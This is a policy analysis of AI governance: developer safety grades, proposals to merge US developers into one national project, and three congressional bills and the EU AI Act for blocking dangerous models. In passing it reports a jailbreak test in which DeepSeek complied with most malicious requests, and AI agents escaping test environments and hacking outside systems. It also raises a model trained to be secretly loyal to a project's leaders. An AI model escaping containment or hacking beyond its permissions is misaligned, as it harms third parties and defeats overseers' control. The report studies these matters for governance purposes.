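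### What developers publish about safety

Too few state-backed developers publish their safety practices for a statistical comparison with private ones. The International AI Safety Report 2026 counted 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks explain which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. G42 published one in February 2025, covering biological threats and hacking. It promised to restrict a model's release if the safeguards were too weak, and to pause development if it could not keep the model secure. Private American developers have made similar promises, but a written promise is weak evidence of what either kind of company will do under pressure.

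The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict controls on AI, graded eight developers in December 2025. The last column below shows which had taken government money by then, not counting shares that state funds bought on the stock market.

| Developer | Grade | Score (an A is 4.0) | Government money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 | Qatar's state fund |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 | MGX |
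| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 | None known |
| xAI | D | 1.17 | MGX and Qatar's state fund |
| Z.ai | D | 1.12 | Several Chinese city governments |
| Meta | D | 1.10 | None known |
| DeepSeek | D | 1.02 | None known |
| Alibaba | D- | 0.98 | 1 percent of one unit |

Z.ai, the developer with the most obvious state backing, scored almost the same as Meta, which had none. The gap between Anthropic and Meta, two private American companies, was far larger. State money therefore explains little of the difference in these grades. The private and state-backed groups also overlap, because Gulf states had invested in three of the American companies. The grades also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, which may disadvantage Chinese developers that mainly follow government rules.

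Direct tests of models avoid this problem, but they rarely isolate the effect of state backing. When CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing unit, used a common jailbreak on several models in September 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek did not yet have state shareholders, so they can't have caused this weakness. The British and American tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 measured the model's hacking ability, which is poor evidence of how carefully its partly state-owned developer manages the risk.

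DeepSeek could now provide a better test, because Chinese state funds bought shares in it in 2026. CAISI could repeat its jailbreak tests on models DeepSeek trained after those investments. CAISI would also need to test a Chinese developer whose ownership had not changed, since safeguards may be improving across the industry anyway.

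## Could a government merge AI developers into one project, and should it?

The US government probably could not make OpenAI, Anthropic and Google merge their AI research without a new law. But a president could steer chips and contracts towards a joint project and shield willing participants from antitrust suits. Supporters of a single project hope it would end the race between American developers and make their models harder to steal. Critics fear that whoever ran it would have too much power.

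### The proposals

The best-known proposal, which is partly a forecast, comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted in 2024 that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would start a government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expected the leading labs to merge more or less "voluntarily" and Congress to spend trillions on chips and power. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies could stay nominally private and work with the government much as Boeing does. Dubach writes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by May 2026 there had been no merger, no trillions from Congress and no coalition of democracies. The forecast still has up to two years to run.

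*Soft Nationalization* predicts that the government will tighten its control in steps and take over a company only as a last resort. It lists thirteen kinds of control, each with milder and stronger versions. Officials might first require reports on large training runs, then require approval before each one, and finally ban runs above a certain size. They could also place permanent inspectors in a lab, as nuclear regulators do at power plants. So far, events have matched this forecast better than Aschenbrenner's.

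Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, wants the United States to build advanced AI in partnership with its allies and with private companies. Under his plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, allies would share the cost and contribute things the United States lacks, such as Dutch chipmaking machines. In return they would get advanced chips and some access to the resulting AI. The United States would host and guard the computers, and would probably make the final decisions. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility.

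Other writers assume a single project and ask how to make it less dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or forbid each new model. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at almost any mental task.) Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and urgent warnings would go directly to top leaders. She bases this partly on a US intelligence alert system that, in its first year, cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

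*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, describes a much narrower project. It would only pre-train models, which is the first and most expensive stage of building them, and test them for safety. Private companies would then adapt the models and compete to sell them.

### What could a president do without Congress?

Congress could pass a law that creates the project, funds it, compensates the companies' owners and gives a safety board the power to make binding decisions. A president acting alone would have to rely on existing laws and money Congress has already approved.

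Existing funds would not be enough to buy the companies. At this year's valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic were together worth about $1.8 trillion. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost 0.4 percent of the American economy in its peak year, equivalent to about $122 billion in today's economy, according to *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). Buying the two companies would cost about fifteen times that. The CHIPS Act's $39 billion would cover only 2 percent of the price. Google would also have no need to sell its AI laboratory.

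A president could press the companies to arrange a merger themselves, as South Korea's government did with LG and another chipmaker in 1999. But that government controlled the banks LG depended on, while American AI developers raise money from many private investors. The developers' boards and shareholders would have to agree, and even if federal officials welcomed the merger, a state or a competitor could sue to stop it.

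Controlling chips would give the government more leverage. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act might let a president make companies accept the project's contracts and direct scarce computing power to it. Other developers might then be unable to train their largest models, which would amount to a ban on rival projects. But Rozenshtein considers the Act's powers over AI ambiguous, and courts might well reject such an ambitious use of it. Control over new chips would also take time to work, because the companies already have large data centres. And the government can't allocate researchers, who could resign. The president has more freedom to act abroad, since the Commerce Department can already license chip exports to allies that join a project and refuse them to countries that don't.

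The DPA could also help companies that want to cooperate. Antitrust law normally treats an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever their reasons. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause in AI development could fall under this rule. A safety defence may fail, because the Supreme Court rejected one from an engineers' association that argued competitive bidding would endanger the public. Companies that lose such a case can owe triple damages.

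Section 708 of the DPA offers companies partial protection from antitrust law. If a president finds that conditions may threaten national defence, officials can invite competitors to draw up a voluntary agreement. The attorney general must then find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies that stay within the approved plan have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. In April 2026 the Justice Department approved an updated version of such an agreement for the nuclear fuel industry. Michael Cadenazzi, a Pentagon official, wants to use these agreements to let military suppliers "work together, essentially collude" (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*).

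Under such an agreement, AI developers could probably share security warnings and test results, and perhaps train a model together. None would have to join. A pause would be harder to fit under the DPA, because the government normally uses the law to get more of something. Officials could answer that national defence includes protecting power grids and other critical infrastructure from AI-assisted hacking.

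The larger obstacle is that a president would have to want the agreement. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Yildirim 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, called their plans "a cartel by another name". By October the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some senators had tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

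Developers can already do some safety work together. OpenAI said in September that it had been cooperating with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not expect to need a waiver. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law allows more cooperation than the companies' request implies. But Just Security notes that official reviews of a planned collaboration often take months, which is slow compared with the pace of AI development.

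For now, American policy favours separate companies. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of several AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord under which each company will improve its internal controls and work with an outside auditor. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some of this will need government support because of the legal difficulties.

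### The case for one project

A developer that expects a rival to launch next month has a reason to cut its safety tests short. A single American project would remove that pressure within the United States. Forethought replies that teams inside the project might still compete, and that regulation could slow several companies down together. Competition also gives companies a reason to publish safety research and look for faults in each other's models. This is a fair reply if governments regulate well, but Forethought accepts that they may not.

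One project might also be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer systems to defend and could use the intelligence agencies' best protection. When Belfield wrote, no private developer met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. But a single project would be a more tempting target, and the government could help to protect several companies instead. Moving everything to a government site would still leave some weaknesses. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that China could sabotage the project's data centres through equipment from existing supply chains.

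Aschenbrenner's strongest argument is that superintelligence will be a military weapon, so leaving it to a company's chief executive would be like giving a businessman a nuclear arsenal. An elected government would at least answer to voters and courts. But a government project could also let one person decide whether to use it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that the president alone can order a nuclear launch, a power that some members of Congress want to limit.

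A project could also pool computing power. Berg and Ho estimate that this would give it four to five times as much as the largest existing developer had, and bring forward the growth in training runs by about a year. The United States could then use part of its lead to work on safety. It is doubtful that the government would do this, because it would find a pause hard to explain if it had justified the project as a race against China.

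### The case against

Forethought tentatively opposes a single project because it would concentrate power. The project's leaders could keep the best AI for themselves, and no American rival would have anything comparable. They might train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and few outside experts would be able to notice. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI will become a de facto world government.

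The narrower project that only trains and tests models is meant to address this, because it would have no products of its own to favour. But without competitors, it would share its best models only as long as its rules required it to, whereas a company that withheld its best models would lose customers. Aschenbrenner trusts public institutions more than AI labs, because courts, laws and military norms have long restrained the American government. He says the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and took him back within days.

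A merger would also remove outsiders who have the skill and the motive to find a developer's mistakes. Researchers at Amazon, which builds its own models, found the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. Independent testers could do some of this work for a single project, but the project would decide how much they saw unless Congress gave them a right of access.

China might respond to an American project by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high with a national project and medium with lightly regulated companies. They think a national project would reduce misuse by terrorists and criminals but leave a high risk of losing control of AI. Supporters of a national project can reply that China may not have enough chips to speed up its AI development much. Belfield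 adds that an allied project would look less threatening, because Washington could not easily plan a surprise attack without its partners noticing.

Finally, if a single project chose a poor method of making models safe, no other American developer would be trying a different one. But each extra project is another chance for something to go wrong. Suppose five independent projects each have a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 percent. A single project would be safer if its risk stayed below that figure. Real developers use similar methods and can make the same mistakes, so the combined risk of five would be somewhat lower, and a single project's risk would have to be lower too for it to be the safer option.

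### How far does the Manhattan Project comparison go?

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, and the energy secretary later called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons recounts.

Private companies did much of the work on the atomic bomb, which makes the Manhattan Project a closer comparison than it first seems. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge. The government owned the plants, set the goal and put the project's orders for materials ahead of almost everyone else's. Officials could direct AI developers in much the same way without employing their staff.

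The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weaker on secrecy. The wartime government hid that project from the vice president and most of Congress, but Soviet spies got into it. An AI project would need enormous data centres and power supplies, which are hard to hide. Aschenbrenner himself does not want to repeat the secrecy, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials.

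A merged AI project would differ from the atomic bomb project because AI already has many customers. The government was the bomb's only customer, and nobody lost a service when the army took charge of the research. More than a billion people now use AI, and their payments help fund the next models. A government that moved all development into a closed project would have to replace that income and explain to businesses why their software had stopped improving. Public use allows criminals to misuse models, a danger the bomb's developers did not face, but it also exposes faults that a small team would miss.

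Civilian AI products already exist, so a government project would probably have to leave existing models with the companies and take over only the most advanced training. Aschenbrenner instead expects civilian products to follow later, as Boeing's airliners followed its bombers. Money is also not the companies' main shortage, since they are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other AI infrastructure.

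### Facts and values

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Merging the American developers would not stop DeepSeek or Moonshot, so the benefit depends on how far behind the Chinese companies are and on how China would react, which nobody can test in advance. Security is easier to investigate, because the government could hire hackers to attack several private labs and one of its own sites, and compare the results.

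People also disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control. Researchers at Forethought put the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control below 10 percent, which is partly why they worry more about dictatorship. Barnett and Scher consider human extinction the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. They also oppose a national project, because they want an international halt instead.

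Some disagreements would remain even with better evidence. If everyone agreed that a single project would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point and raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship by three, some people would accept that tradeoff and others would refuse it. They might also disagree about who should decide, because people in other countries would have to live with the result of an American project without a vote on it. Belfield's partnership would give some of their governments a voice, but not China's or most others.

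## Would a general law work better than orders to single companies?

A government can control what AI developers release without merging them. It can keep sending orders to one company at a time, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026, or it can pass a law that covers every large developer and sets out in advance when officials may stop a model. By early December, members of Congress had proposed three such bills, but Congress had passed none. The European Union already has such a law.

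### One dangerous model, two procedures

Suppose an American developer has been selling a new model for two weeks when outside researchers get it to carry out most of an attack on an electricity company's network.

If the Commerce Department hears the news, it can send the developer an export letter the same evening, as it did to Anthropic, without giving its evidence or explaining how to get the restriction lifted. The developer would find it hard to sue, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the usual law on court review of government agencies. The developer would therefore have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and the restriction could last for weeks or years in the meantime.

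The *FRONTIER Act*, one of the three bills, sets out a longer procedure. The steps below follow its July text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the government. The assessor would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours if it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

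The secretary could then suspend the model with a provisional order. Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. Suppose the secretary skips it and serves the order on 1 March. The order must state its preliminary basis, the conditions for lifting it and any repair that would be enough. The developer asks for a hearing on 2 March. The secretary must show the developer the information behind the order, prove that the evidence is adequate, and decide by 1 April. The order lapses a week later unless the secretary has replaced it with a final one, which needs written findings and lasts up to 90 days. Renewing the final order requires a fresh finding.

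The developer could not ask the federal trial court in Washington to overturn an order until the order was final, unless it claimed that the act itself was unconstitutional. It would have 30 days to appeal the court's decision to the D.C. Circuit.

Under this bill, too, the June order would probably have ended before a judge reviewed it. But Anthropic would have known from the start what the government thought was wrong and how to end the suspension. The department might also have struggled to justify the order. The bill covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", and Anthropic found that rival models could reproduce the exploit. The government could reply that another clause excludes only information people can get from a source other than an AI model, which suggests that help from a rival's model doesn't count as public.

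### Three bills in Congress

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find that all three bills share a basic structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would arrange for advanced models to be evaluated, the government could block dangerous ones, and states could keep stronger laws of their own.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced in July, revised in November | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
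| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |
| Regulator | A new under secretary in the Commerce Department | A new regulator in the same department | CAISI, the department's testing unit |
| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk | Any release of an advanced model | Use of a frontier model inside or outside the company |
| Power to block | Emergency order | Refusal of approval | Secretary can block a release or issue an emergency order |
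| Evaluators | Private assessors | Private assessors | Government staff inside the companies |

The MONITOR Act is the clearest example of approval regulation, in which a company may not sell a product until a regulator agrees, as with new medicines in the United States. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could sell a model until the government found it dangerous. The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive, because only the FRONTIER Act would then allow the model to be sold. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The White House would presumably disagree, since it insisted in July that OpenAI had not needed permission to release GPT-5.6.

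Requiring approval is useful only if the tests behind it are good. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on an ordinary new drug in about ten months, and an AI developer may replace its model twice in that time. An understaffed AI regulator would have to delay every launch or approve models it had barely examined. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about an earlier proposal. It adds that because there are only about five leading developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch.

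The SAFE AI Act takes the general-law approach. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before staff or customers used them, and models would have to meet government safety standards. Developers would be liable when a model did something unintended that harmed outsiders. CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grew and to keep people meaningfully involved in developing them. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

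In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas, although his bill relies on outside organisations. Under the FRONTIER Act, assessors would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, but each developer would choose its own, which would give an assessor that wanted repeat business a reason to be lenient.

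None of this is close to becoming law. The original FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as still pending there. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised one. A new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills.

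### What the EU can already do

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or have independent experts do so, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with sales of $30 billion could owe $900 million. Under the July FRONTIER Act, which has a maximum penalty of $10 million a day for one violation, a developer that defied an emergency order for 90 days could also owe $900 million.

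The EU lets developers launch AI models without prior approval. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks themselves, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Commission checks their work and can intervene, and developers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

The first big test may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Commission had reportedly already asked them how they contain and test their models.

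According to an October report in The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over these incidents because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission has at least two possible replies. First, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real systems, though their developers had not meant them to. Second, if a model was already on sale in Europe when it escaped, its developer had a duty to manage its risks. Neither reply is certain to succeed. The first could fail because an accident in a simulation may not count as real-world testing.

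The American bills mostly avoid this problem. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers development and internal use as well as release, and the SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test a model before the company's own staff used it.

### The case for ad hoc orders

Ordering a single company to act is faster than passing a general law, but once the law existed, officials could act just as fast under it. The June order, which used an existing power, took effect in an evening, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. However, the Act's emergency orders would be available almost immediately, and the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act without notice.

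Secrecy is a better reason, because an order that explained exactly how a model helps to break into a power grid would help anyone who wanted to do so. This justifies hiding the technique, but not the legal basis or the standard the model failed to meet. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary black out sensitive passages of a published order and give Congress the withheld material in a classified annex. Just Security argues that the Commerce Department could have published guidance in June on the threat and how companies should deal with it, but doubts that the department has any tool besides private directives unless the government accepts broader safety rules.

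The hardest argument to answer is that AI changes faster than legislation. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that one of the bill's own sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models only a month after its introduction. An incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had exposed the gap. The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a measure of computing power. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a dangerous model could fall below the line. The July text lets the regulator raise that threshold but not lower it. (The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks at a tenth of that amount.)

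Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, warns in a statement published by Capitol Releases against trying to write perfect rules and "freezing them in place". He prefers competing private assessors who are held accountable for results. Congress could also set the procedure in law and let the regulator update the tests, because rules about who decides, on what evidence and for how long would probably go out of date much more slowly than a list of dangerous abilities.

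### Favouritism and planning

When officials choose one company and give no reasons, nobody can tell whether they chose fairly. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation in the supply chain case gave people grounds to suspect the June order too, but they had no standard to judge it by. If officials had published a hacking test and only one of two models with the same score lost its licence to operate, that model's developer would have good evidence of unequal treatment.

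A published test would also let developers strengthen their safeguards before they sign up customers. This is one reason to support the transparent, statutory blocking power that Anthropic called for in June. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such a law, because it can afford compliance costs that might be too high for a smaller rival. The FRONTIER Act limits that advantage by requiring an outside assessor only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

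But a general law does not by itself prevent favouritism. The two supply chain statutes apply to all sorts of suppliers, and Hegseth still used them in a dispute with one company over its contract. The FRONTIER Act also leaves room for favouritism. Before making a formal finding, the secretary must apply any relevant test methods that the department has published, but the emergency provisions do not require it to publish any.

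### Safeguards for a general power

Past cases suggest what a law would need to contain:

- Officials should run the same published tests on rival models before they block one, or soon afterwards in an emergency. In June they blocked Fable over a technique that, by Anthropic's account, worked on every rival it tried.
- Reasons should come before the decision. The Pentagon wrote down its rationale for the supply chain designation only after Hegseth had announced it.
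- Every order should expire unless officials justify it again. The June letter applied until further notice.
- A judge should be able to hear an urgent challenge within days. The June order ended before any court ruled on it, and the FRONTIER Act would keep most challenges out of court for up to 45 days.
- An order should restrict only the dangerous use where that is possible. Lutnick's letter also stopped vetted partners from using Mythos to repair software. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary limit particular users, purposes or channels of access.
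- Testers need protection from political pressure. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) carries an Associated Press report that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre had received a request to report informally to a White House office.
- Developers should not choose or employ the people who assess them. American aviation officials let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and did not fully understand a flight-control system that contributed to two crashes and 346 deaths.
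- The regulator should not make money from its decisions, as the government arranged to do with Nvidia's and AMD's chip sales in China.

A law would also have to stop officials from going back to the old powers whenever the new one was inconvenient. The July FRONTIER Act addresses this by making its emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick based his letter partly on the risk that foreign military intelligence would use Anthropic's models. An official who gave that reason without mentioning a catastrophe could argue that the bill still allowed an export letter.
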